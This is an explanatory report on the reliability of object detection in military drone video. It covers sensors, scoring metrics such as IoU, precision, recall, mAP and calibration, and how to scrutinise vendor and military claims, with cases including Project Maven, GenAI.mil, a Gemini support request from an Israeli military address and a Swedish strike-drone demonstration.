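# Object detection in military drone video: how reliable it is and how to check what vendors claim

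## The task, the video and the kinds of model used

Object detection is the computer-vision task of locating objects of specified kinds in an image, usually by drawing a box around each, and labelling each by kind. Armed forces use it to find vehicles, people and other drones in drone video, because their drones record far more footage than analysts can watch. Most of the software is purpose-built. Engineers collect aerial images of the things a force wants to find, people draw boxes around those things, and engineers train a model on the marked images. Some militaries and suppliers now also try general-purpose models such as Google's Gemini. A buyer, auditor or journalist can test whether either kind of model works on a given drone over a given country without seeing inside the model.

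### Drone video as the analyst receives it

The US military calls drone footage full-motion video, to distinguish it from still images. BigDATAwire (2017) reported that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's new programme to automate analysis of this footage, said analysts stared at screens for 6 to 11 hours at a time. The Department of Defense article *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* (2017) described a workforce overwhelmed by incoming data, including millions of hours of video. Much drone footage shows nothing of interest. A drone may circle a compound for a whole shift while one car arrives and leaves. A detector therefore runs mostly on frames with nothing to find, and it could report a false detection in any of them.

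A surveillance drone typically carries a daylight camera and an infrared camera in one steerable mount, and the operator switches between them. The daylight camera records colour, shadow and texture but is of little use at night. The infrared camera detects heat, so a running engine or a person stands out against cold ground even in full darkness. However, infrared images lack colour and most painted markings, and they usually have fewer pixels. A truck that has stood long enough to reach the temperature of the road can be hard to see. Operators can also invert the display so that hot things appear black instead of white. Infrared video therefore differs greatly from the training data of a model trained on daylight colour images, even when the scene is the same.

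Height and zoom determine how many pixels an object takes up. The usual measure is ground sampling distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. In a frame 1,920 pixels wide that spans 384 metres of ground, each pixel covers 20 centimetres. A car 4.5 metres long is then about 22 pixels long, and a person seen from straight above, half a metre across the shoulders, is two or three pixels wide. If the drone doubles its height with the same lens and zoom, each pixel covers 40 centimetres and the car takes up only a quarter as many pixels. A camera pointing straight down records roofs and the tops of heads, while a slanted view shows sides and long shadows. In a slanted view, walls also hide part of the scene, and objects at the far edge of the frame look smaller than those at the near edge. One flight can include all of these views within a few minutes.

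The video is then sent over a radio link. Most links don't have enough bandwidth for raw video, so the equipment compresses it, storing mainly the changes between frames and discarding fine detail. A viewer would hardly miss that detail in most of the picture, but an object ten pixels long consists of nothing else. When the signal weakens, frames become blocky or freeze. Some feeds also arrive with crosshairs and coordinates printed over the picture. A supplier's test on the clean recording from the camera therefore doesn't show how well a model works on the video the analyst will use.

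### Five jobs under one name

"AI target recognition" and similar phrases used by suppliers and officials can cover five different jobs, and a system may do one of them well and another badly. The US Army, for example, uses "aided target recognition" for a tool that it has tested with an operational unit and is adapting for drone missions. According to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*, the Army trains the tool's models on images of relevant targets from a range of environments so that they can spot hidden or camouflaged targets.

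Suppose a pickup truck drives along a road below a drone. Detecting it means marking its position in the frame with a box. Classifying it means deciding that it is a truck rather than a car, bus or tank. Most detectors output the box and the label together, but either can be wrong on its own. For example, a box can fit the truck exactly but be labelled "tank". Tracking means linking the boxes from frame to frame as the same truck. At 30 frames a second, a truck that stays in view for a minute yields up to 1,800 boxes, and only tracking shows that they are all the same vehicle. If the truck passes under a bridge and reappears, a weak tracker counts it as two vehicles.

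Identifying the truck means establishing more than its kind: which model it is, whose it is, or whether it is the same one that left a certain yard that morning. Opposing armies may drive the same tank, and soldiers and farmers may drive the same pickup. Often the picture doesn't contain the answer, and analysts have to use other sources, such as the reported positions of friendly units.

Whether the truck may be attacked depends on who is inside, what they are doing, who is nearby, the law of armed conflict and the orders in force, so deciding it is not a vision task. The US Army treats it as a separate step. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how an army corps developed its targeting software, lists what soldiers practise in exercises: finding potential targets, identifying them, locating them, filtering down to the lawful ones, ranking them, assigning them to firing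 units, and firing. A detection score covers only the beginning of this sequence. A product that labels its boxes "targets" therefore implies a legal conclusion that a detector cannot reach.

### Three kinds of model

A closed-set detector can report only the classes on the fixed list used to train it. The YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family is the best-known example. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that Shanahan directed, began with 38 classes, chosen mainly for the fight against Islamic State, according to the Department of Defense. Such detectors can be fast and small enough to run aboard a drone. When an object that isn't on the list appears, the detector either misses it or labels it as something similar. Adding a class requires new labelled images, retraining and then retesting.

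An open-vocabulary detector lets the user name the objects to look for. The user types a phrase such as "white pickup truck", and the model returns scored boxes around whatever best matches it. Grounding DINO and Google's OWLv2 work this way. This is useful for a force that meets unfamiliar vehicles and has no time to collect images of them. But users can also name objects that the model detects poorly, and "pickup", "truck" and "lorry" may produce different boxes on the same frame. A tester therefore has to treat the prompt's wording as part of the system, recording it and keeping it fixed.

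A multimodal chat model, such as Gemini, GPT, Claude or Qwen-VL, is a general assistant that accepts images or video and answers in text. An analyst can ask one how many vehicles are in a yard. Some of these models return box coordinates on request, but a text answer alone may give no location to check, and the model may answer the same question differently the second time. Services often pass the model only a sample of the frames in a long video, so it can miss an object that appears and disappears between them. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an unnamed Google DeepMind researcher who considered such models too slow and too large to run on something like a drone. He also said that Google offers them as general-purpose models and has not specifically trained or evaluated them for surveillance or weapons. Google has nevertheless received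 a support request about Gemini from an Israeli military address.

The term "vision-language model" covers both open-vocabulary detectors and multimodal chat models, since both learn from images and text together. A product may also combine different kinds of model, such as a closed-set detector that draws the boxes and a chat model that writes the summary. Either model can then cause an error in the summary, so a buyer should ask what each one does.

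### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

To score a model, testers compare its output with ground truth, the labels people have made for the same footage. Suppose people label ten vehicles in a short clip and a model produces twelve detections. Eight detections match labelled vehicles, and four are false alarms on sheds, rocks or shadows. The model misses the other two vehicles. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, here 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of real objects that the model finds, here 8 of 10, or 80%. A vendor could truthfully quote the 80% without mentioning that a third of the detections were wrong.

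Now add an hour of empty desert from the same flight, in which the model raises another 16 false alarms. Recall stays at 80%, because the desert held no vehicle to miss. Precision drops to 8 of 28, or 29%. Nothing about the model has changed, and the footage is now closer to what analysts watch. (Ground truth has errors of its own. If a labeller overlooks a small car and the model finds it, the score sheet shows a false alarm.)

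A test is zero-shot if the model has not been trained on examples from the task. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on such examples, here labelled frames from similar flights, and it usually raises the score on similar footage. Either kind of result can be valid if the test frames were kept out of the training. This is easy to get wrong with video because neighbouring frames are almost identical. A supplier who randomly splits the frames of one flight between training and test has more or less trained the model on the test frames.

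### From Project Maven to GenAI.mil

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work founded Project Maven on 26 April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (2017). He told the team to work first on drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. He initially asked for algorithms to detect and classify objects and raise alerts, but not to identify them or decide whether to attack. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the team, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, and said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". In December 2017 the team sent its first algorithm to the Middle East, for use on video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. It picked out people, vehicles and types of building, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. The press soon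 reported an accuracy figure for it, which means little without the test conditions.

Google was the Pentagon's partner on Maven. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a petition against the work, several resigned, and the company chose not to renew the contract. As Nolan recounts, Google then published AI principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It removed that pledge in February 2025.

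Maven continued without Google and grew into the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir. According to Probasco, it gathers data from many sensors, uses computer vision to help soldiers identify and choose targets, and passes strike requests up the chain of command. Its inputs still include object detection from drone video, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*. Officials cited in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, said the platform had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the start of the US operation against Iran. One of them credited it with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day, but the officials did not say how many of the detections behind those strikes were correct.

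The Pentagon introduced general-purpose models separately. On 9 December 2025 the War Department (2025), the name the Pentagon has used since that year, announced that Gemini would be the first model on GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI. The platform was meant for about 3 million personnel and, according to Google Cloud (2025), for unclassified work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the software would help the military analyse video and imagery quickly, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025). The official release contained no measurement of how well Gemini does this.

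GenAI.mil had grown to almost 1.7 million users by early July 2026, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). On 31 August the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model, both cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) explains that Anthropic's Claude is missing because the company insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in late August a federal judge ruled the designation illegal. The announced uses of ChatGPT are planning, policy, logistics and administration, not analysing drone video.

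Google made the larger change in spring 2026, when it agreed to let the Pentagon run Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. The agreement states that the technology should not be used for autonomous weapons, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Two DeepMind researchers resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one of them, Sofia Liguori, left over the company's existing military contracts. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* notes that public reporting does not establish that Google's models select targets on their own. In the same article, Shanahan, now retired, questions whether the rush to deploy AI compromises rigorous testing.

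### The checker's task

A claim such as "recognises targets with 90% accuracy" can't be tested against footage until its terms are defined. The checker has to specify which of the five jobs is meant, which kinds of object, which model and prompt, which camera at what height, and how many misses and false alarms the user will accept. This report covers scoring first, because the same output can get very different scores under different methods. It then examines what vendors and militaries claim and what each claim omits. Next it explains how vision-language models work and what they lose in aerial video, and covers published tests of general-purpose models and the effects of changes in weather, place, sensor and viewing angle. It then turns to three areas that need their own tests: detecting small drones in flight, identifying who or what is in a detection box (including civilians and protected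 sites), and human review. A buyer needs all of this before writing an acceptance test, with pass marks fixed in advance, and deciding who should carry it out.

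## How detections are scored, and why "90% accurate" can mean many things

A supplier who calls a detector "90% accurate" may mean that it found 90% of the vehicles in a test, that 90% of its boxes were right, or that it gave the right answer for 90% of image tiles, most of them empty. The same model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. To calculate any of these figures, a tester matches the model's boxes to the labelled ones, counts hits, misses and false alarms, and combines the counts. Choices at each step can change the result substantially.

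### Matching boxes to labels

Take again the clip with ten labelled vehicles and twelve detections, eight of them right. Scoring software decides which eight by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area where the two boxes overlap ÷ area they cover together

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't touch have an IoU of 0. The software usually works through the detections from the most to the least confident. It pairs each one with the labelled object of the same class that it overlaps most, provided no earlier detection has taken that object. If the IoU reaches a set value, commonly 0.5, the pair counts as a hit, or true positive (TP). A detection left without a partner is a false alarm, or false positive (FP), and a labelled object left without one is a miss, or false negative (FN). Duplicates count as false alarms too, as *RIF-YOLO-N*, a paper on detecting tiny objects, specifies,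 so two boxes on one truck make one hit and one false alarm. In these terms, precision, recall and the F1 score that combines them are:

precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. The clip's precision of 67% and recall of 80% give an F1 of 73%.

None of these formulas includes true negatives, the places where the model correctly drew no box, because an image has an unlimited number of them. Accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were correct, therefore can't be calculated for boxes. A supplier who quotes an accuracy figure must have defined it in some special way or be using the word for something else.

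Precision alone is just as easy to misread. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, ran Grounding DINO on 3,592 aerial and satellite images with the words "Aerial view of" before each class name. The model's precision was 92.6%, with only 160 false alarms, but it missed 84,544 of 86,558 objects, a recall of 2.3%. The same paper reports a "69% false positive rate" for another model, OWLv2, meaning that 69% of its detections were wrong (100% minus precision). The term normally means the share of empty cases that a model wrongly flags.

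Testers also choose which mistakes count. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on unpublished military footage. It merged tanks, military trucks and civilian cars into one "vehicle" class because the models were trained on civilian data with no tank class. That was reasonable, but it meant a model lost no points for failing to tell a tank from a civilian car.

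### Thresholds, curves and mean average precision

A detector gives each box a confidence score, and the user discards boxes below a chosen threshold. Suppose a test has five vehicles and a model returns seven boxes. The table shows what happens as the user lowers the threshold to admit one box at a time.

| Threshold | Box let in | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | hit | 100% | 20% |
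| 0.90 | hit | 100% | 40% |
| 0.80 | false alarm | 67% | 40% |
| 0.70 | hit | 75% | 60% |
| 0.55 | false alarm | 60% | 60% |
| 0.40 | hit | 67% | 80% |
| 0.20 | false alarm | 57% | 80% |

A supplier could truthfully quote 100% precision or 80% recall for this model, but no threshold gives both. Plotting precision against recall for all thresholds gives the precision-recall curve, and average precision (AP) is the area under it. At each level of recall, the usual method takes the best precision available at that level or any higher one. Here that is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.4, then 0.75 up to 0.6, 0.67 up to 0.8, and zero beyond, because the model never found the fifth vehicle:

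AP = 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.68

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP values for all classes:

mAP = (AP of class 1 + … + AP of class K) ÷ K

Every class has equal weight, however rare it is in the test, so a buyer who mainly cares about one class should ask for that class's AP.

Two versions of mAP are common, and suppliers don't always name the one they use. mAP50 requires an IoU of 0.5, while mAP50:95 averages the results at ten IoU settings from 0.50 to 0.95, which rewards tight boxes. In the test by Liezenga and colleagues, the same output from the best model scored 29.3% on mAP50 and 15.9% on mAP50:95. The stricter score also varied widely with object size, from 54.9% for large objects to 7.7% for those smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, the size that matters most from the air.

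mAP was made for ranking algorithms. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) cautions that it gives relatively little information on how well one particular configuration performs. An analyst works with one threshold and never sees the rest of the curve, so a buyer needs precision and recall at that threshold. Nor can the buyer carry a threshold over from one product to another. When *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025) looked for the threshold with the best F1 for each of several detectors on everyday photographs, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.78.

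Scores also depend on the scoring software. In *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026), one trained model scored 0.845 with one toolkit and 0.8357 with another. It scored 0.872 on the validation images, which the researchers had used to choose among versions of the model. Retraining with other random seeds also moved the result by about a point (0.01). These differences don't matter if a product leads by 20 points, but a one-point lead may be due to the toolkit or to luck.

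### Rare objects

A tester can cut footage into tiles, check only whether the model reports a vehicle in each, and define accuracy as the share of tiles it gets right. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tiles contain a vehicle. The model flags 90 of those, so its recall is 90%. It also raises a false alarm on 5% of the 9,900 empty tiles, or 495 of them. Only 90 of its 585 alerts are right, so its precision is about 15%. But it is right on 90 vehicle tiles and 9,405 empty ones, so its accuracy is about 95%, which is lower than the 99% a model would get by never reporting a vehicle.

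If the supplier tests this model on 5,000 tiles that contain a vehicle and 5,000 empty ones, the model finds 4,500 of the vehicle tiles and raises 250 false alarms, so its precision is 95%. To reach even 50% precision on the original footage, it would have to raise false alarms on fewer than 1% of empty tiles. *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) recommends precision-recall curves for such unbalanced data because neither precision nor recall uses true negatives, but the test still needs a realistic share of empty tiles.

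Some published tests of vision-language models ask only for classes that are present in each image, which an analyst would not know in advance. *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) found that the developers of the Qwen2.5-VL chat model had tested it this way on one benchmark. Detectors normally have to look for every class on the list, and the shortcut greatly reduces false alarms. *PinGround* (2026), whose tests include images from VisDrone, a public set of drone footage, uses the same method. In the test by Tsourveloudis, Grounding DINO's F1 was 0.5% with all 80 class names in the prompt and 7.4% when he asked only for classes that were present, one at a time.

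### Small boxes

The usual IoU threshold of 0.5 is much harder to reach for small objects. Suppose a model draws a box of the right size but 5 pixels too far right and 5 too far down. If the object is 100 pixels square, the boxes share 95 × 95 = 9,025 pixels and together cover 10,975, so the IoU is 0.82. If the object is 20 pixels square, they share 15 × 15 = 225 pixels out of 575, and the IoU is 0.39. A car is about 20 pixels long when each pixel covers 20 centimetres of ground. The software would record this box as both a miss and a false alarm, although an analyst looking at it would see the vehicle at once.

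Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, give the general formula for two boxes of equal width w and height h that lie dx pixels apart sideways and dy pixels apart vertically:

IoU = (w − dx)(h − dy) ÷ (wh + w·dy + h·dx − dx·dy)

In one set of infrared drone images, the smallest people filled a box of about 4 by 12 pixels, and a person of median size filled one of 12 by 19. If a predicted box is off by two pixels sideways and one down, its intersection over union (the area it shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover) is 0.30 for the smallest people and about 0.65 for a person of median size.

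Researchers have proposed more forgiving rules. Zhang and Su used one based on the distance between the boxes and the difference in their sizes. It accepted 83.8% of the boxes that had failed the 0.5 test and had no other person nearby. This supports their complaint about IoU, but their rule is generous. With their settings, a box of the right size passes if its centre is within about 11 pixels of the true one, so it could pass without touching a person 4 pixels wide. In *Toward Versatile Small Object Detection with Temporal-YOLOv8* (2024), van Leeuwen, Fokkinga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO kept IoU but lowered the requirement from 50% to 1%, because they wanted to measure how well a model directs an operator's attention. They also did not penalise several boxes on one object, or one box across several objects.

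Large objects can also fail to match for unimportant reasons. Liezenga and colleagues found that some labels included a tank's gun barrel while the model boxed only the vehicle, which lowered the IoU even though the model had found the tank. They suggest that looser matching might have given higher and more useful scores. A buyer who only needs to find the tank can accept a looser rule, but can't compare the resulting score with one measured at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

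### Frames, tracks and flight hours

Suppose a drone films for two hours at 30 frames a second, and four vehicles each stay in view for one minute, or 1,800 frames. The model draws a box around one vehicle in all of its frames, another in 90%, a third in 80% and the fourth in none, for a total of 4,860 correct boxes out of a possible 7,200. It also draws 540 false boxes on rocks and roofs. These come in short bursts, which the tracking software joins into 30 false tracks. A tester can score this output in three ways.

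| Scored per | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | 4,860 of 7,200 boxes, 68% | 4,860 of 5,400 boxes, 90% |
| Track | 3 of 4 vehicles, 75% | 3 of 33 tracks, 9% |
| Mission | 1 of 1 flights with vehicles flagged, 100% | Not measurable from one flight |

The supplier could advertise 90% precision even if ten out of eleven alerts the analyst saw were wrong. Long, easy tracks add thousands of correct boxes to the count, while each brief false alarm adds only a few wrong ones. But the analyst has to look at every alert once, whether it lasted a minute or half a second.

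The result per track also depends on how much of the track the model has to detect. The table counts a vehicle as found if the model boxed it in at least half its frames. If the requirement were 85%, only two of the four would count. If a single frame were enough, a vehicle boxed once by chance would count as found.

The system raised 30 false alarms in two hours, or 15 per flight hour, one every four minutes. Unlike precision, this rate doesn't rise or fall with the number of vehicles that happen to pass, so a tester can measure it on empty footage and multiply it by the hours a unit flies. It also puts the perfect mission score in perspective: at 15 false alarms an hour, the system would flag almost every empty flight as well. (Four vehicles and one flight would of course be far too few for a real test.)

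Research papers on tracking more often report MOTA and MOTP, as *Continuous Tracking and Recognition of Small Objects in Video Streams* does. MOTA (multiple object tracking accuracy) is 1 minus the total number of misses, false boxes and identity switches divided by the number of labelled boxes. For this flight it would be 0.60 if the tracker never confused two vehicles. MOTP measures how closely the tracker's boxes fit the labelled boxes they match. Both metrics score boxes in frames, so neither shows how many interruptions an analyst should expect.

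### Whether a confidence of 0.8 means 80%

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Zhang and Su explain that detections with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct eight times out of ten. To check this, a tester groups detections on labelled footage by confidence and calculates the share that are correct in each group. Here is an invented example with 1,000 detections.

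| Average stated confidence | Detections | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| 80% | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| 60% | 300 | 135 | 45% |
| 40% | 200 | 70 | 35% |

This model is overconfident, and an analyst who treated its top confidence band as near certain would be wrong one time in five. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and hit rate across the bands, weighted by the number of detections in each. *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023) gives the formula for detectors. This model's error is 14.5 percentage points.

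A detector with a high mAP can still report misleading confidences, because mAP depends only on the order of the scores. If an engineer halved every confidence, mAP would stay the same, but the stated percentages could no longer be trusted. *Beyond Classification* (2023) concluded that modern detectors are "intrinsically miscalibrated". A detector can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for boxes of certain sizes or in certain parts of the image. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) proposed measuring the error by a box's position and size as well. Maps made this way show that detectors are generally worse calibrated near the edges of an image, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). This matters for drone video because many vehicles first appear at an edge.

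The hit rates hold only for similar footage and the same matching rule. Adding hours of empty desert would lower all of them.

### Chat models without usable scores

Many multimodal chat models return boxes without confidence scores. A purpose-built detector calculates a score for each candidate box, but a chat model writes the coordinates as text, piece by piece. It computes a probability for each piece, but that probability concerns which number to write next, not whether a vehicle is there. In *LMM-Det*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2025) averaged these probabilities over each box's coordinates, but the result didn't separate boxes usefully. They then trained their model to write a score beside each box.

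A proper precision-recall curve requires ranking the boxes by confidence score, so it can't be drawn for a model that gives no scores. If a tester gives every box the same score, mAP depends on the arbitrary order in which the software lists the boxes. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* therefore compared chat models with detectors by precision, recall and F1 instead of mAP. For the detectors, it reported F1 at the confidence threshold that gave the best result on the test images. This slightly favours the detectors, because a user in the field has to set the threshold before seeing the footage.

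Text output also has to be converted into boxes. The procedure in *IoU-PD* (2026) tries to extract four coordinates from each answer and counts the answer as invalid if it can't. A supplier who left invalid answers out of the test without saying so would raise the score, but for the analyst each one is still an object the model failed to mark.

A buyer can ask a chat model to state its confidence in words or numbers, but has to check that confidence like any other score. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) compared chat models' confidence with how often they answered questions correctly. When confidence was taken from the text probabilities of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the calibration error was 7.6 points on one set of questions and 28.4 on another. The tests didn't involve drawing boxes, but they give no reason to assume that calibration measured on one kind of material holds for another.

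### Errors in the labels

Labelling errors also limit how high any model can score. Suppose a test contains 1,000 vehicles, and the labellers overlooked 50 of them and labelled 50 sheds as vehicles. A perfect detector would report all 1,000 vehicles and none of the sheds. The scoring software would match 950 of those detections to labels, count the other 50 as false alarms, and count the 50 sheds as misses, so the detector would score 95% on both precision and recall. Nobody could confirm a claim of 99% with these labels, and a model that had learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes might even score higher than the perfect detector.

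Missing labels are common. Li and colleagues examined boxes that their test had marked as errors on COCO, the most widely used set of everyday photographs, and found that many were correct detections of objects that had not been labelled. van Leeuwen and colleagues report that several popular video datasets, including VisDrone, often leave the smallest objects unlabelled. In their own data, labellers tended to draw boxes too large around tiny objects. If two people draw 20-pixel-square boxes around the same car, and the boxes are offset by 5 pixels both horizontally and vertically, their IoU is 0.39, too low for either box to count as correct when scored against the other.

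A tester can estimate the ceiling on a model's score by having two people label the same sample independently and scoring one set of labels against the other. Checking only the model's false alarms for vehicles the labelers missed can raise the score but never lower it, so the tester should also recheck a random sample of hits and of frames where the model reported nothing.

### Matching the measure to the use

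An analyst searching recorded footage for every white pickup can work down a ranked list of clips. The tester should measure recall per track within the part of the list that the analyst has time to view, which is the share of real vehicles that appear there. AP is informative here because it depends on the order of the scores, while tight boxes hardly matter. Many false alarms may be tolerable if missing a vehicle has serious consequences. Tsourveloudis thinks this could hold for search and rescue even with OWLv2, which raised 2.2 false alarms for each correct detection. However, OWLv2 still missed three quarters of the objects.

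For live cueing, where the system alerts an analyst who is watching other things, the main figures are recall per track and false alarms per flight hour, both measured at the threshold the unit will use. The tester should also record how long a vehicle was in view before the alert, since even a correct alert is of little use once the vehicle has left the frame. A loose matching rule is reasonable as long as the box leads the analyst to the vehicle.

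Testing a vehicle count requires one-to-one matching between detection boxes and vehicles. Under the rule used by van Leeuwen and colleagues, one large box over three parked trucks would score as three correct detections but add only one to the count. For moving traffic, the tester also has to check how often the tracker splits one vehicle into two or merges two into one. The total alone is a poor test, because ten missed trucks and ten false alarms leave it correct.

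## What vendors and militaries claim, and what each claim leaves out

Suppliers of military detection software seldom publish its recall or its false alarms per flight hour. They more often announce a successful demonstration, the share of strikes that hit, the hours their software saves or the number of drones they have delivered. Such claims can be accurate yet tell a buyer little about how often the software finds a vehicle in drone video. They usually leave out the denominator (the total that the successes are counted from), the conditions behind the result, or a comparison. The table lists what a buyer should ask for.

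| Kind of claim | Denominator | Conditions | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or benchmark score | All labelled objects, or all detections | Footage, classes, threshold, matching rule | Another model or an analyst on the same footage |
| Staged demonstration | All attempts, including rehearsals and aborted flights | Objects on the range, weather, help from company staff | A human crew, or a random choice among the objects |
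| Strike or hit rate | All drones launched, or only those that reached the target | Type of target, jamming, definition of a hit | Equally skilled crews without the software |
| Labour saved | All hours, including time spent checking alerts | Type of material | Objects found before and after the change |
| Number fielded | All drones in service | Whether the software is installed and in use | Results of units without it |

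### Accuracy figures

Trajectory Magazine, citing Defense One, reported that Project Maven's first algorithm was about 80% accurate on people, vehicles and types of building a week after combat trials began. The magazine did not mention the test footage, the confidence threshold or the false-alarm rate.

The 80% could have been recall, precision or the share of boxed objects that got the right label, which counts neither misses nor false alarms. If it was an average over classes, it could also hide poor performance on one class. For example, a model would average 80% if it scored 95% on buildings, which are large and don't move, 85% on vehicles and 60% on people.

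A week is also a short time to label enough new footage for a proper test, so the number may have come from a small sample or from operators' impressions. The team planned to refine the algorithm over the following months, so the figure applied to one early version at most. There was no figure for analysts either. Trajectory Magazine notes that the work is tedious and that tired analysts make mistakes, which is a good reason to test them on the same footage.

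A false-alarm rate can be just as hard to interpret. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a false-positive rate of 1.6% for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles. This could mean that 1.6% of Zvook's alerts are false, in which case operators could trust nearly all of them. It could also mean that Zvook flags 1.6% of harmless clips. If each station judged consecutive ten-second clips, it would process 8,640 a day and could raise up to 138 false alerts.

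### Gemini and the support request from an Israeli military address

In July 2024, someone using an Israel Defense Forces (IDF) email address asked Google's cloud division for help making Gemini more reliable at identifying objects such as drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. This account comes from internal documents described in The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026). The sender's name matched that of a publicly listed employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology company. Google's support staff made suggestions and ran internal tests. After several messages, the sender reported that the problem had resolved itself.

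A former Google employee attached these documents to a confidential whistleblower complaint that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received in August 2025. In it, the whistleblower describes CloudEx as an IDF contractor and alleges that another Google employee, who received a copy of the first message, worked on the IDF's cloud account. Google's AI principles, which included a pledge on weapons and surveillance, were still in force at the time. Google had repeated them in federal filings, so the whistleblower argues that it misled investors. Anyone can file such a complaint, and doing so does not automatically start an investigation. The SEC declined to comment, and neither the IDF nor CloudEx responded to the newspaper.

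The complaint also claims that the work was related to Israel's operations in Gaza, but it cites no specific evidence. CloudEx sponsored a 2024 conference, "IT for IDF", where officials praised cloud computing as important to operations in Gaza. The sponsorship suggests a business interest in the military, but it doesn't establish where the footage came from. The Jerusalem Post's coverage of the complaint relied on The Washington Post's reporting, so it isn't independent confirmation.

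Google denied breaking its principles. A spokesperson said the company had answered a general question with standard help-desk information and provided no further technical assistance. The spokesperson added that the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, and that this was too little for any meaningful use.

Google's prices offer a way to test that last argument. The Washington Post reports that Google's separate video-analysis service tracks objects free for the first 1,000 minutes, then charges 15 cents a minute. At that rate, $200 buys about 22 hours of analysis, or about 39 hours with the free minutes included. Gemini was priced by the token, the unit of data that a model reads. In mid-2024, Google's developer list price for Gemini 1.5 Pro was $3.50 per million tokens for shorter prompts, and a second of video took up about 258 tokens. An hour of video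 therefore cost about $3.25, and $200 bought about 60 hours, not counting the charge for the model's written answers. The CloudEx account may have used a different version of Gemini or a different price plan.

Either total is enough for a trial or for searching a few dozen hours of selected footage, but far too little for routine surveillance. Keeping a drone over one area around the clock produces 720 hours of video a month, and 39 hours is about 5% of that. Google's figure is good evidence against large-scale use through this account, but it doesn't rule out smaller-scale use that mattered, or use through other accounts.

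Nobody in this dispute published an accuracy figure, and the two newspapers describe the fault differently. The Washington Post writes that Gemini sometimes failed to analyse the footage properly, while The Jerusalem Post writes that it occasionally failed to identify drones, soldiers and other objects. A tester would record these as separate problems, because an analyst can see when a service returns an error but can't tell when the model has missed a soldier without returning one. The case shows that someone with a military address tried a general-purpose model on aerial video and found it unreliable. It is not known how unreliable the model was or whether it improved.

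### Staged demonstrations

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snowy test range at Karlskoga in Sweden, found several objects and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. The flight was part of a programme run by the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors to develop a cheap loitering munition, a weapon that searches from the air before it attacks. The Swedish company Scaleout Systems supplied the onboard AI. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*.

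People still set the parameters of the mission and pressed the button to start it, and a pilot stood by to take over. TechRadar also reports that the drone stayed connected throughout. All the processing took place on board, so the system may well keep working when an enemy jams the radio link, but a flight with a working link doesn't demonstrate that.

The published accounts don't state how many objects were on the range, whether any were civilian vehicles or decoys, or how many earlier attempts had failed. The number matters because a drone choosing at random among four objects would pick the right one a quarter of the time. BAE Systems Bofors' release about the event doesn't mention the strike.

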